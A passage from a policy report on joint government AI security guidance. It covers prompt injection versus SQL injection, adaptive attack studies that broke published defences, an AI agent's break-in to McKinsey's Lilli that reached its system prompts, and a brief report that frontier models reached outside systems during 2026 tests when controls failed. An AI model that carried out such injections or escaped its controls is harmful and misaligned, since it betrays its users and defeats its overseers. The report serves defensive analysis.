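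Contracts therefore matter most for losses between businesses. The customer-service firm could ask the model company for 30 days' notice of every model change, access to the old version during that time, and compensation if the company breaks either promise. A small firm will rarely get such terms from a large model company. The EU's AI Office may publish free template terms for contracts between makers of high-risk systems and their suppliers. Small buyers could at least cite these when negotiating, but their use would be voluntary.

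## How much of the guidance is specific to AI

A contract that requires a supplier to follow the joint guidance adds little if the supplier already follows a general security standard with the same requirements. The contract's value therefore depends partly on how much of the guidance is missing from general standards.

### The replacement test

We can test whether a piece of advice is specific to AI by imagining ordinary software in place of the model and asking whether the advice still makes sense. The advice to require a second login check applies to payroll staff as much as to staff who run a chatbot. Letting only a few people copy the model weights is an old measure applied to something new, since the same advice makes sense for a customer database. The advice to watch for inputs unlike the training data is specific to AI, because ordinary software has no training data.

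The agencies don't sort their advice by how specific it is to AI. The table below gives this report's own classification of the 17 guidelines from 2023 and the ten data practices from 2025, and other readers might place some items differently. An item is in the first class if deleting the words about AI would lose nothing important, and in the second if the advice still works after replacing the AI object with an ordinary one. It is in the third if either change would make a large part of it meaningless.

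| Class | 2023 guidelines | 2025 data practices | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary security, unchanged | 7: supply chain, technical debt, infrastructure, incident management, testing before release, ease of secure use, sharing lessons | 7: integrity checks, trusted infrastructure, classification and access control, encryption, storage, deletion, risk assessment | 14 |
| Ordinary security, new object | 7: staff awareness, threat modelling, secure design, assets, documentation, model protection, updates | 3: sources and provenance, signed revisions, privacy techniques | 10 |
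| Only because of machine learning | 3: choice of model, monitoring behaviour, monitoring inputs | 0 | 3 |

Just over half of the 27 items are ordinary security measures, and only three exist because of machine learning. One of the three is the choice of model, where the NCSC and its partners discuss the number of parameters and adversarial training (training a model on examples of attacks). Another is input monitoring, which is partly ordinary security because any web server can log requests, but only a learned model has "out-of-distribution" inputs, meaning inputs unlike those it learned from.

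None of the ten data practices is in the third class, though one includes federated learning, in which several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. This count understates how much of the 2025 document concerns machine learning. The NSA and its partners devote about three pages to the ten practices and 11 to the data supply chain, poisoning and drift, where most of the AI-specific material appears.

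### Two borderline items

The guideline on protecting the model continuously is in the second class, but it could be in the third. It mainly addresses the risk that attackers can reconstruct a model by querying it. Ordinary software can have the same problem. If a courier's website calculates prices from weight and distance, a competitor can enter a few hundred parcels and work out the formula, so a rate limit makes sense there too. However, the guideline also applies this old control to a new threat, which is that attackers may reconstruct the training data. A model can memorise the letters it learned from, while a price formula contains no customer records.

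The guideline on monitoring behaviour is in the third class, though it arguably belongs in the second. A hand-written junk filter also gets worse when senders replace "prize" with "reward", so its owner should measure its accuracy too. But an attacker can change a hand-written list only by editing it, and a hash would reveal the edit. A filter that retrains on users' reports changes every month anyway, and an attacker's false reports arrive by the same route as honest ones. The guideline's request to tell intrusions from natural drift is therefore much harder to meet with a learned model.

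Depending on where these two items go, between two and four of the 17 guidelines exist only because of machine learning.

### The case that AI is ordinary IT

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners probably wouldn't see this count as a criticism. In the 2026 agent guidance they write that "AI systems are fundamentally IT systems", because they run on software and hardware, use networks and exchange data with other services. They want organisations to manage AI risks within their existing security frameworks rather than as a separate discipline. An appendix lists what an organisation should have in place before it uses agents, and most of the list is ordinary security, such as expiring credentials and tested incident plans. In an interview with BCS, the British professional body for computing, GCHQ similarly described the NCSC's AI work as building on its long-standing cyber expertise.

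A February 2026 break-in supports this view. The security company CodeWall ran an autonomous hacking agent against Lilli, an AI platform that McKinsey's consultants use for research and client work. Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI* reports that the agent found 22 API endpoints (addresses that accept requests from other programs) that required no login, then used SQL injection to gain full read and write access. According to the timeline in CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026), McKinsey closed the open endpoints two days after the agent found the flaw. D'Angelo's *McKinsey's Lilli Looks More Like an API Security Failure* reports McKinsey's statement that outside investigators found no evidence that anyone had accessed client data.

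None of this required an attack on the model. Rajat Rai, a security director at another company, told The Stack that these were "classic AppSec failures", meaning ordinary flaws in application security. But he also pointed out that the agent had reached 95 system prompts and could have rewritten them. That kind of damage was new, because in most applications an intruder who can write to the database can falsify records but can't change how the program works. Lilli's instructions were text that the intruder could edit, so a real attacker could have changed the answers every employee received.

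Experts have made a similar argument about AI agents that attack other systems. In *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026), Matt Hartman, a former senior CISA official, says that companies can monitor agents, limit their permissions and detect unusual activity, though this makes the agents somewhat slower and less capable. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models from four companies reached real systems during security tests in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. These incidents are good evidence that ordinary weaknesses remain common, but because AI was the intruder, they are weak evidence about how attackers break into AI systems.

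In the agent guidance, the agencies write that governance designed for people doesn't always work for agents, and that security tools and standards for agents are immature. They want organisations to strengthen AI-specific practices as well as established ones.

### Why prompt injection is not SQL injection

The best argument on the other side comes from the NCSC, one of the same agencies. In December 2025, it published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. He had noticed that many security professionals assumed the two attacks were alike, and he considered the comparison dangerous. Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025) points out that the NCSC had encouraged the comparison two years earlier by suggesting that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of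 the future".

Parameterised queries stop SQL injection because a database handles commands and data differently, but a language model does not separate the two. Suppose a recruiter's system sends a model the instruction "score this CV" followed by a CV with the hidden text "approve this candidate for interview". The model receives both as one sequence of tokens and predicts which token is likely to come next. The developer can put markers around the CV, but the markers are also tokens. David C therefore thinks developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

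He prefers to compare the model to a confused deputy, like the procurement agent that paid a false invoice. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy by making it check who is asking. He calls language models "inherently confusable" because this fix doesn't work for them, and advises developers to limit the damage instead. If a system can't tolerate the remaining risk, a language model may be a poor choice for it.

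He recommends dropping a model's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing. While an assistant reads a stranger's email, for example, it should have no access to tools the stranger couldn't use. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, as it can the £50 refund limit, but the assistant then can't pay a genuine invoice from a new supplier.

This and most of his other remedies pass the replacement test. Limiting privileges, enforcing limits in ordinary code and logging failed requests are all old measures. The tally counts advice, so it doesn't measure how new the flaws are. A document could recommend only ordinary measures and still address a problem that no ordinary software has.

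Established security measures also have limits here. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) discusses defences that track where information came from and restrict what untrusted sources can cause. These defences can fail if the attacker is an insider or if someone has labelled a source wrongly. For example, they may let a colleague's email trigger a payment even when the colleague is stealing money. In such cases, a classifier is still needed to determine whether the text is an attack.

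The NCSC and its partners could have made prompt injection, a new flaw, more prominent in 2023. They name it in their introduction but not in any of the 17 guidelines, where the closest equivalent is "adversarial inputs". A web developer who read only the guidelines might well assume that a good input filter was enough, but David C warns against relying on filters that block known phrases.

### How well the defences hold

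Research since late 2025 mostly supports David C, although the best models have become much harder to fool. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (users' own attempts to get round a model's rules). For most of the defences, the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers, several of them from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, adapted their attacks to each defence and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

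One of the 12, called spotlighting, marks which parts of a prompt to trust. In the researchers' tests, fixed attacks from an existing benchmark succeeded as little as 1% of the time against defences of this kind, while adapted attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against spotlighting. David C lists marking data as one way to make attacks harder. It probably does hinder an attacker who tries a few standard phrases, but these results suggest it does little against a determined attacker. The researchers deliberately allowed themselves a lot of computing power, so their figures don't show what a typical criminal would achieve.

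Models did better in a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026). The British and American government AI institutes took part in the project. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models and succeeded 8,648 times. An attempt counted as a success only if the model's final answer also gave the user no sign of the attack. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

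A rate of 0.5% means that one attempt in 200 worked, and an attacker can send 200 emails very cheaply. However, participants could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, and real attackers often lack this information. The researchers therefore treat their results as an upper bound for attacks of this kind rather than an estimate of how often they happen.

*INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on longer tasks, such as fixing and deploying software. Attacks succeeded 19.6% of the time on average. In cases where attacks often worked, 58.2% succeeded without a defence, about 44% when separate models screened text for danger, and 14.3% when the agent's instructions included extra warnings. The warnings made some models less useful, and an attacker who adapted to them would probably succeed more often.

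Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind report the newest results in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026). They found that attacks from the public competition now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. They then replaced the human attackers with 16 cooperating AI agents, which had up to 320 attempts at each of 100 scenarios. Gemini 4 Argon, the most robust model they tested, resisted in 87 scenarios over the first 150 attempts and in 66 over all 320. Three leading open-weight models each resisted in only one scenario.

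These figures probably overstate the danger to a real product. The researchers switched off Google's protections outside the model, and the attackers' goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's request, which a model may be less likely to refuse. Still, even the best model failed more often as the attempts added up, whereas a parameterised query protects against SQL injection as well after 320 attempts as after one. Stronger attacking models also did better. Kurakin and colleagues conclude that developers should use several layers of defence rather than rely on hardening the model alone, as the agent guidance also advises.

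### What incident data can settle

Records of real attacks so far suggest that ordinary weaknesses matter more in practice than those specific to AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) finds an extensive academic literature on attacks against AI but relatively few documented incidents. Attackers overwhelmingly prefer cheaper and more reliable methods, such as phishing, stolen credentials and compromised suppliers. *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2025) examined 753 posts in which developers discussed security problems in AI projects. The most frequent problems included incompatible software components and unsafe loading of saved files, which is the weakness that malicious pickle files exploit.

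Such evidence is biased towards problems that people notice. A developer can see that a library doesn't work but can't see a backdoor in the weights. A successful prompt injection may be harder to spot than a stolen password, because the answer may look normal and the log may show only authorised actions. Nobody knows how many of these attacks have gone unnoticed, but The Record reports that attackers have used prompt injection to reveal the hidden instructions of Microsoft's Bing chatbot and to steal secrets through GitHub's Copilot, a coding assistant.

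Simple counts of "AI incidents" don't help much either. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, includes the Lilli break-in. Someone could count it as an attack on an AI system and cite it as evidence of a new danger, although the agent got in through a type of flaw that is nearly 30 years old. A more useful record would separate how the attacker got in from what the attacker could do afterwards, and an investigator could apply the replacement test to each. In the Lilli case, the way in would count as ordinary and what the attacker could do afterwards as partly new.

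Even perfect records of past attacks would be of little help in predicting the next few years. SQL injection was first described in the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, once a large share of websites used databases. David C fears a similar wave as companies add language models to most of their applications. If he is right, there have been few incidents so far partly because agents worth attacking have only recently appeared.

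### Is generic advice a fault?

An organisation with weak security needs generic advice most. No defence against prompt injection would have protected Lilli's open endpoints. The agencies also told providers to use the 2023 guidelines alongside established security practice, and never presented them as a complete or separate body of knowledge. Keeping AI within that practice lets the people who already manage passwords and backups take charge of the AI system, instead of a separate team that does neither.

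The ten items in the second class are probably the most useful to an experienced security team, which knows how to restrict access and track changes but may not realise that a system prompt needs the same care as program code. The guideline on assets covers this, and a company that followed it would be able to detect and reverse a rewritten prompt like those an intruder could have planted in Lilli.

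The guidelines' main fault is that they don't mark which items are familiar and which are new. A company that already meets a general baseline, such as CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals, has to read all 27 items to find the 13 that add something. It could also easily conclude that its existing tools cover everything, the mistake David C wrote his article to correct. Labeling each item would have taken the agencies very little effort and helped experienced readers see where their usual methods stop working.

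## US guidance before and after the 2025 change of administration

US agencies led or co-led four of the six joint documents, so the series depends heavily on their support. Three of the six had appeared when Donald Trump returned to the presidency on 20 January 2025. Continued US support would mean that the earlier documents still stand, new ones appear, the people and offices behind them remain, and the agencies still want makers to bear the burden of security.

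### The older texts

For voluntary guidance, the nearest equivalent to being in force is that the agencies still publish it and refer readers to it.

American officials had presented the 2023 guidelines as part of President Biden's AI policy. Four weeks before their release, Biden had signed Executive Order 14110, directing the Department of Homeland Security, CISA's parent department, to work with allies on AI risks to critical infrastructure. CISA also said the guidelines complemented the voluntary commitments that the White House had obtained from AI companies. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing officials to review actions taken under the old order and to suspend, revise or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy.

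The guidelines survived, probably because their authority never came from Biden's order. They were advice from 23 agencies to companies, based on technical frameworks that predate the order. A US president also can't withdraw a text that British and Australian agencies publish on their own websites.

In October 2025, CISA still listed the 2023 guidelines, the 2024 deployment guidance and "Engaging with Artificial Intelligence" among its AI publications. The NSA's press release on the 2023 guidelines was still online in August 2026. This is weak evidence of support, because pages stay online unless someone removes them. CISA's list also left out the data guidance it had co-written five months earlier, which suggests that staff had neglected the page.

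The newer documents are better evidence of whether US guidance changed with the administration. The 2025 data guidance builds on the 2024 deployment guidance, so the agencies still considered the older text sound. It also takes its definition of AI from a statute that Biden's and Trump's orders both use.

### New guidance since January 2025

CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025) announced the data guidance on 22 May 2025, four months into Trump's term. The guidance on operational technology followed that December and the agent guidance in May 2026. The agencies published three documents in the 14 months before the inauguration and three in the 22 months after. The pace was somewhat slower after the inauguration, but six documents are too few to establish a trend, and the longest gap, from April 2024 to May 2025, fell mostly under Biden.

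The data guidance shows how the agencies adapted a technical text to a new president. In a passage on statistical bias, the NSA and its partners write that Executive Order 14179 "mandates" that government entities develop AI "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". This overstates the order, which uses those words in its statement of purpose, not in its instructions to agencies. The advice that follows recommends auditing training data regularly, making it representative, and keeping training and test data separate, and doesn't mention ideology. This is good advice under any president, for example for a hospital whose training letters nearly all come from one clinic. The British, Australian and New Zealand agencies also signed the document, although the order doesn't apply to them.

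The reference to the order means that somebody edited the text after 23 January 2025, but much of it may be older, so the data guidance alone doesn't show that the new administration wanted this kind of work. The next two documents are stronger evidence. In December 2025, CISA's acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, promoted the operational technology guidance, warning that AI's promise "must be matched with vigilance", as quoted by Beard (2025) in *CISA and partners release guidance on integrating artificial intelligence for operational technology*. In HSToday's *CISA and Partners Release Guide to Secure Adoption of Agentic AI*, Nick Andersen, who was acting director by May 2026, linked the agency's work on AI to "President Trump's Cyber Strategy for America". He would probably not have done so if the president wanted to stop that work.

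The United States also joined the Five Eyes warning of June 2026 about advanced AI. But in October 2026 the NSA and other US agencies, acting without foreign partners, issued voluntary incident practices for frontier AI developers.

### People and offices

About 1,000 people, nearly a third of CISA's workforce, had left the agency by June 2025, according to Axios. That figure is 18 months old, and CISA may have hired people or lost more since then.

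The departures of Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord in April 2025 mattered more for secure by design than the total number of departures. The two had led the initiative and its pledge. Much of their work was persuading companies, which takes years of follow-up and personal contacts that are harder to pass on to a successor than documents.

The NSA's AI Security Center, which led the 2024 and 2025 guidance, still exists but is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced the center in September 2023, according to Fortune's *NSA starts AI security center with eye on China and Russia* (2023). The name probably changed between the beginning of October 2026, when the NSA's website still used the old one, and 20 October, when a press release used the new one.

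The new name reflects the president's vocabulary more than a new mission. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, explains that Trump is trying to rebrand AI with an existing term of art. Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities. On its page, NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, the centre claims "decades-long SI expertise", which makes sense only if SI means ordinary AI. Its stated tasks are to counter vulnerabilities, work with industry and promote good security practice, which fit the guidance it published under the old name.

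A company that searches US websites for "AI security" could miss advice that uses the new term, and foreign partners still write "AI". The next joint document will need to use one term or explain both.

The centre's place within the NSA is less certain than its mission. It belongs to the Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, through which the agency works with industry. In September 2026, Matishak reported that the NSA's reorganisation had left the Collaboration Center's future unclear. General Joshua Rudd, the NSA director, had given the agency 30 days to make the changes. Current and former officials told Matishak that the leadership knew such speed would "break things". DiMolfetta (2026) also reported, in *NSA plans major reorganization with new AI, China and cyber centers*, that the reorganisation would begin in October. The new mission center for AI could give the existing centre's security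 specialists more support or absorb them into a unit with other priorities.

CISA's standing in Washington also seems to have weakened. On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate the government's dealings with infrastructure operators, AI companies and civil society groups. Geller (2026), in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*, reported that CISA was "nowhere to be seen" in the project. The omission is notable because working with infrastructure operators is one of CISA's main jobs, and operators with questions about AI systems may now have two federal bodies to consult.

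But CISA's absence from the launch doesn't mean the White House has shut it out of AI security altogether. The agency took part in the October incident practices. In early December it issued a joint statement with the NSA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director on recent advances in cryptography and cybersecurity.

### What the agencies ask of makers

Some of the agencies' recent publications include much less about the principle that makers should bear more of the responsibility for security, but the agencies have not renounced it.

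| Date | Publication | What it asks of makers | What it asks of organisations that use technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | CISA's announcement of the 2023 guidelines | Own customers' security outcomes, be transparent, make secure design a top priority | Read the guidelines and make informed decisions |
| May 2025 | The 2025 data guidance | Make "every effort" to filter malicious and inaccurate training data | Verify outside data and review makers' claims |
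| June 2026 | The Five Eyes leaders' statement | Follow secure-by-design and secure-by-default practices | Take five practical steps |
| November 2026 | CISA's alert on AI-driven attack tools | Nothing | Take ten actions |

The data guidance is as demanding as anything from the Biden years, at least for companies that build foundation models. The agencies probably began writing it before the inauguration, which would make it partly a product of those years. In October 2025 CISA's website still carried the statement, from an older article, that AI manufacturers "must prioritize security" throughout a product's life.

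The Five Eyes leaders addressed business leaders in general. *Five Eyes Group Issues Urgent Call to Tackle Frontier AI Threats* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that they called for secure-by-design and secure-by-default practices, but their five steps were to limit systems' exposure to outsiders, patch faster, deal with outdated systems, tighten access and prepare for incidents. A software company can take these steps on its own network, but none of them would make its products safer for anyone else.

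CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026) goes further in this direction. Agentic offensive frameworks are tools, such as ARTEX and PentAGI, that use AI agents to automate stages of an attack. CISA reported responding to many incidents involving them at federal agencies, state and local governments, and infrastructure organisations. The alert's ten recommended actions, which include phishing-resistant login checks, separate network segments and rehearsed incident plans, are all for network defenders, and none are for the companies whose products the attackers exploit.

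The omission is notable because CISA's advisories on attacks in 2023 and 2024 often included a passage for software manufacturers as well as defenders. CISA could reasonably have left one out here because a hospital under attack can disconnect a server today, while a manufacturer may need a year to remove a class of flaws. The agency had also stressed secure by design again in its August 2026 review of exploited vulnerabilities. One alert therefore doesn't prove that CISA has changed its mind, though it does show that the agency no longer raises the principle at every opportunity.

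The clearest retreat was on binding rules rather than guidance. Four days before leaving office, Biden signed Executive Order 14144, which aimed, among other things, to require companies that sell software to the federal government to send CISA evidence of secure development for CISA to check. Trump removed those provisions in June 2025 with Executive Order 14306, and the White House called them unproven and burdensome. They applied to software in general, and the AI guidance never depended on them. But they would have given the government a way to hold some software makers to secure development practices, while the guidance is voluntary.

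### Whether the thinner base matters

One view is that technical guidance remains useful after a change of administration because the technical problems stay the same. A malicious model file still runs its hidden command, for example, so the advice to open it in isolation still applies. CISA made a similar point in the November alert when it wrote that the new tools change only the speed and scale of attacks, not attackers' techniques or the vulnerabilities they target. An organisation that had followed the 2024 guidance on access, patching and logs would already have taken several of the ten actions.

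The partnership also protects the series because other agencies can write guidance if one has a bad year. Australia led the 2026 agent guidance, and Canada's cyber security centre contributed to the November alert, which refers readers to separate Canadian and British advice on the same threat. CISA itself remained productive, co-leading the operational technology guidance about six months after Axios reported that it had lost nearly a third of its staff.

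The other view is that publishing guidance takes the least effort. Someone then has to revise it, explain it to companies and find out whether it helps. The NCSC and CISA promised in 2023 to review their guidelines regularly but have published no results, and CISA has neglected the list on its website. Neither failing clearly began with the staff cuts, but an agency with fewer people is less likely to correct them.

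Security practitioners disagreed along similar lines about the November alert. In *US agencies issue guidance on agentic offensive frameworks* (Zurier, 2026), John Strand of Black Hills Information Security compares the government to a weather station and says that issuing warnings is what it should do. Harry Thomas of Frenos thinks the warning came late. He describes someone at a small water utility who receives an alert at 2 a.m. and has to work out what to disconnect without cutting off the water. He wants the government to pay for monitoring that small operators can share and for regional responders who understand industrial systems.

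Arithmetic supports Thomas. A week has 168 hours, so a utility needs more than four full-time employees to have one person watching for alerts at all times, even if nobody takes a holiday. Many small utilities have fewer IT staff than that. More guidance, even if it is good, won't solve this staffing shortage.

CISA learned about the attack tools partly by responding to break-ins, and its smaller workforce must divide its time between that work and writing guidance. Demand for incident response is also growing. *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies* (Greig, 2026) describes the alert alongside reported incidents at dozens of federal departments, state agencies and large companies. A CISA spokesperson declined to tell Greig how many federal agencies the AI-driven tools had affected, so outsiders can't estimate how much of the agency's time goes to responding to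 them.

On this evidence, the US still helps write the joint guidance but does less to help organisations follow it. The first view is right about the texts, which have needed little from the US government since publication, and the second is right about organisations that can't apply them without help. Partner agencies can take over the writing, as Australia did in May 2026, but they can't replace direct US support, such as sending responders to an American water utility.

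## Who follows the guidance, and how anyone would know

Uptake of the joint guidance can mean that other authors cite it, that standards bodies and governments write its contents into their own rules, that organisations carry out its advice, or that the advice makes their systems safer. None of these guarantees another. A hospital might cite the 2023 guidelines in its AI policy but run its model on an unprotected server, or it might do nearly everything in them without having heard of them. The evidence on citations and rules is fairly good, but it is thin on whether organisations follow the advice and very weak on whether the advice makes systems safer.

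### Citations and rules

The clearest influence is on a technical specification from ETSI, a European standards body. Seven of the 13 principles in ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (TS 104 223, 2025) have almost the same titles as the 2023 guidelines. For example, the NCSC's "Identify, track and protect your assets" became "Identify, track and protect the assets". The guidelines influenced the specification through a voluntary code of practice on AI security from the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). According to DSIT's *Mapping of the AI and software security services market* (2026), ETSI's later standard builds on both that code and the 2023 guidelines. ETSI cites the guidelines under seven principles, but not under those on staff awareness and monitoring behaviour, which also have matching titles, so counting citations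 would miss some of the influence.

ETSI's specification makes some of the advice firmer. Companies can choose whether to adopt it, but developers that do "shall" release hashes for the model components they make available to others. Preview access and versioned APIs are only recommended ("should"). The specification leaves out free audit logs and the management of technical debt, and it reduces the rule on provider responsibility to a duty to pass on warnings about threats that developers can't resolve. A company could therefore meet the specification without following all the 2023 guidelines.

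A citation can also have little effect. ETSI lists 21 publications as necessary for applying the specification, including frameworks from Cisco and Amazon, but uses them only to point readers to related advice. A reference in a procurement rule or a bank supervisor's requirements would matter more, because a supplier that ignored the cited guidance could lose a contract and a bank could face a penalty.

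Citations by AI companies are harder to interpret because several of the largest helped with the 2023 guidelines. ETSI's list includes documents from Google and OpenAI and one that IBM produced with the World Economic Forum, and all three companies had contributed to the guidelines. If Google's security policy cited the guidelines, that would show that its staff knew the text, but Google might have suggested the matching practices to the agencies itself. A statement that Google had changed a particular practice because of the guidelines would be much better evidence of their influence.

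Companies that sell AI security services seem to know the official documents well. For its market study, DSIT surveyed 50 of them, about 45% of the market it had identified, between November 2025 and January 2026. Before mentioning any document, it asked which guidelines they referred to when creating or selling services. NCSC guidance was the most common answer (58%), followed by the companies' own internal processes (54%), the British code (50%) and the ETSI standard (48%). "NCSC guidance" could mean any of the agency's many publications, so the survey doesn't show how many companies use the 2023 guidelines.

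These companies also have a commercial reason to know which guidance their clients may want to follow. Those that knew the documents gave them an average score of 6.1 out of 10 for expected influence. Many that gave high scores said the documents mainly confirmed what they already did, so a high score doesn't necessarily mean anything changed.

### What firms say they do

DSIT has also asked ordinary businesses about AI security, in its *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024) and its *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026).

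| | 2024 survey | 2025/2026 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | January to February 2024 | August to December 2025 |
| Sample | 350 businesses in nine sectors that used AI or were considering it | 2,112 businesses across the economy |
| Who answered the AI question | The 239 that used AI | The 31% that used AI, were adopting it or were considering it |
| What DSIT asked about | Security practices "explicitly regarding the AI technology you deploy" | Security practices to manage the risks of using AI |
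| Had such practices | 40% | 24% |
| Did not have them | 47% | 69%, of which 38 points planned them within 12 months and 31 had no plans |

The later question included businesses that were only considering AI and had nothing to secure yet, so the drop from 40% to 24% probably doesn't mean that firms became less careful. The 31% of all businesses that answered included the 21% that had adopted AI. If every business with AI security practices was among the adopters, about 35% of adopters had them (24% × 31 ÷ 21).

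The 2024 sample was also unusual. DSIT's contractor called 10,924 businesses and interviewed 3% of them. Of those interviewed, 29% followed Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security standard, compared with 5% in a broader survey from 2023. DSIT warns that the results don't represent businesses in general.

The answers are also vague. Of the 150 businesses in the 2024 survey that had AI security practices or intended to have them, 29% couldn't say what they were or would be, and 27% mentioned firewalls for AI. A "no" is ambiguous too, because 10% of businesses without specific practices said their general security already covered AI, which is close to what the agencies recommend.

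Neither question mentions the joint guidelines, so the answers can't show whether anyone acted on them. The 2024 interviews began six weeks after the guidelines appeared, too soon for most firms to have changed much. Their results would still be a useful baseline if DSIT asked a similar sample the same question again.

The 2024 survey gives some reason to doubt that customers will push vendors to improve. The agencies' idea of "secure by demand" depends on customers knowing what to ask for, but when DSIT asked businesses what security features they expected AI companies to build into their products, 39% expected nothing specific and another 33% were unsure.

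The 2025/2026 survey covered government security guidance in general. Of the businesses that had seen any, 38% reported making at least one change as a result, while 46% said they had done nothing, up from 39% a year earlier. Only 1% of businesses named the NCSC unprompted as a source of information or advice. AI developers are more specialised readers and may respond more often, but DSIT's figures don't show whether they do.

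GAO, the US government's auditor, published an assessment of AI and cybersecurity in November 2026, but it did not audit who follows AI security guidance. It reviewed literature, interviewed officials, academics and companies, and held a multi-day meeting of experts. GAO concluded that defenders have too little data and guidance on how to use AI security tools, and that there are no widely accepted criteria for judging what generative AI can do in attack or defence. The joint guidance would fill little of that gap, because it is mainly about protecting AI systems, not using them for defence. One of GAO's 16 policy options is to improve how organisations apply fundamental security practices, which implies that basic practice is still uneven.

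GAO has checked practice much more directly in another field. According to FedScoop's *Work needed to fortify systems against quantum threats, watchdog says* (2026), it audited 24 federal agencies against selected practices for post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, and none had fully addressed them. GAO could do the same for AI by choosing a few guidelines that an auditor can verify and checking whether agencies that run AI systems follow them. Such an audit should also count the practices that each agency had partly adopted, because "fully" is a demanding standard.

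### Whether systems are safer

Many of the available figures on harm count attacks that use AI, so they are weak evidence of how well organisations protect their own AI systems. In CIR Magazine's *UK firms report rise in AI-driven cyber attacks*, for example, a Databarracks poll of 500 IT decision-makers found that 25% of organisations had experienced an AI-driven attack, up from 12% in 2025. Victims also can't easily tell whether AI wrote a phishing email. Most of the organisations that DSIT interviewed assumed that attackers used AI but weren't explicitly aware of it in attacks against them.

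DSIT's 2024 survey came closer to the right question by asking organisations that had outsourced their AI development whether they had found a vulnerability or suffered a breach as a result. Neither had happened to 81%, while 11% had found a vulnerability without a breach and 4% had suffered a breach. Only about 35 businesses had outsourced development, so the 4% is one or two firms, far too few to compare firms that follow the guidance with firms that don't. Some of the 81% may also have had a breach without noticing.

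In 2026, models from several frontier developers reached outside systems during tests, including one from OpenAI, a contributor to the 2023 guidelines. The controls around some models failed, and contributing to the guidelines didn't prevent this. But the incidents don't prove that any developer ignored the guidelines, which are mostly about keeping attackers out and set no measurable limit on a model's actions. A developer that discloses such an incident is following the guideline on sharing lessons.

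### Why compliance is hard to count

Use of Cyber Essentials is much easier to measure than use of the joint guidance, which has no certificate for buyers to request or statisticians to count. Under Cyber Essentials, an independent body certifies that an organisation has basic controls in five areas, such as firewalls and software updates. The share of large businesses that hold the certificate rose from 21% to 35% in a year, according to DSIT's 2025/2026 survey. Some organisations told DSIT that clients were asking for it or that insurance would be too expensive without it, and 26% of large businesses now require it from suppliers, up from 10%.

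The guidance also doesn't require companies to tell the NCSC or anyone else whether they follow it. Voluntary reports are likely to come mostly from companies with good news, and even among signers of CISA's pledge, only a small share are known to have published a report.

The hardest problem is that the advice overlaps with what firms do anyway. In the 2025/2026 survey, 24% of businesses had controls in all five Cyber Essentials areas, but only 17% had heard of the scheme, so at least 7% had the controls without knowing the scheme existed. Counting controls as proof of the scheme's influence would wrongly include these businesses. The same mistake is easy to make with the joint guidance, since about half of the 2023 guidelines and 2025 data practices are ordinary security measures.

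Comparing firms that know a document with firms that don't only partly solves the problem. DSIT made this comparison among 200 companies that sell software security services. It asked about their services before mentioning its Software Security Code of Practice, so that they wouldn't adjust their answers to fit the code. Companies that knew the code were slightly more likely to offer services that matched it. DSIT warns that this doesn't prove the code made a difference, because a company that takes security seriously is more likely both to read codes and to offer such services.

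### A study that could isolate the effect

Random assignment would remove that problem. The guidelines are public, but the agencies can choose at random who gets help applying them. Suppose the NCSC recruits 1,200 firms that build products on other companies' models. It randomly picks 600 to attend a two-day workshop on the 2023 guidelines. The other 600 get a two-day workshop on general security, so that both groups receive the same amount of attention. They can attend the guidelines workshop once the study is over.

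Testers visit every firm before the workshops and again a year later, without knowing which workshop the firm attended. They check whether ordinary code limits what the model can do, whether the firm logs prompts, and whether it can restore an earlier system prompt. This avoids relying on firms' descriptions, which were very vague in the 2024 survey. The testers also try the same set of prompt injections on each product, to measure safety as well as practice.

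Suppose that at the start, 30% of the firms in each group use code to limit the model's actions. A year later, 50% of the AI workshop group and 42% of the general workshop group do so. The share rose by 20 percentage points in the first group and 12 in the second, so the effect of the AI workshop is 8 points. Comparing only the AI workshop group before and after would give an effect of 20 points.

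The study has to be large because chance alone can produce a difference of several points. With 200 firms in each group, the margin of error would be about 10 points either way, so an 8-point difference could easily be luck. With 600, it would be just under 6 points.

Some firms in the general workshop group would read the guidelines on their own, and some in the AI workshop group would ignore them. If 80% of the AI workshop group used the guidelines and 30% of the general group did, the AI workshop led half the firms to use guidelines they otherwise wouldn't have. An average effect of 8 points across the whole group would then mean an effect of 16 points among that half (8 ÷ 0.5). This assumes that the AI workshop changed firms' practices only by getting them to use the guidelines.

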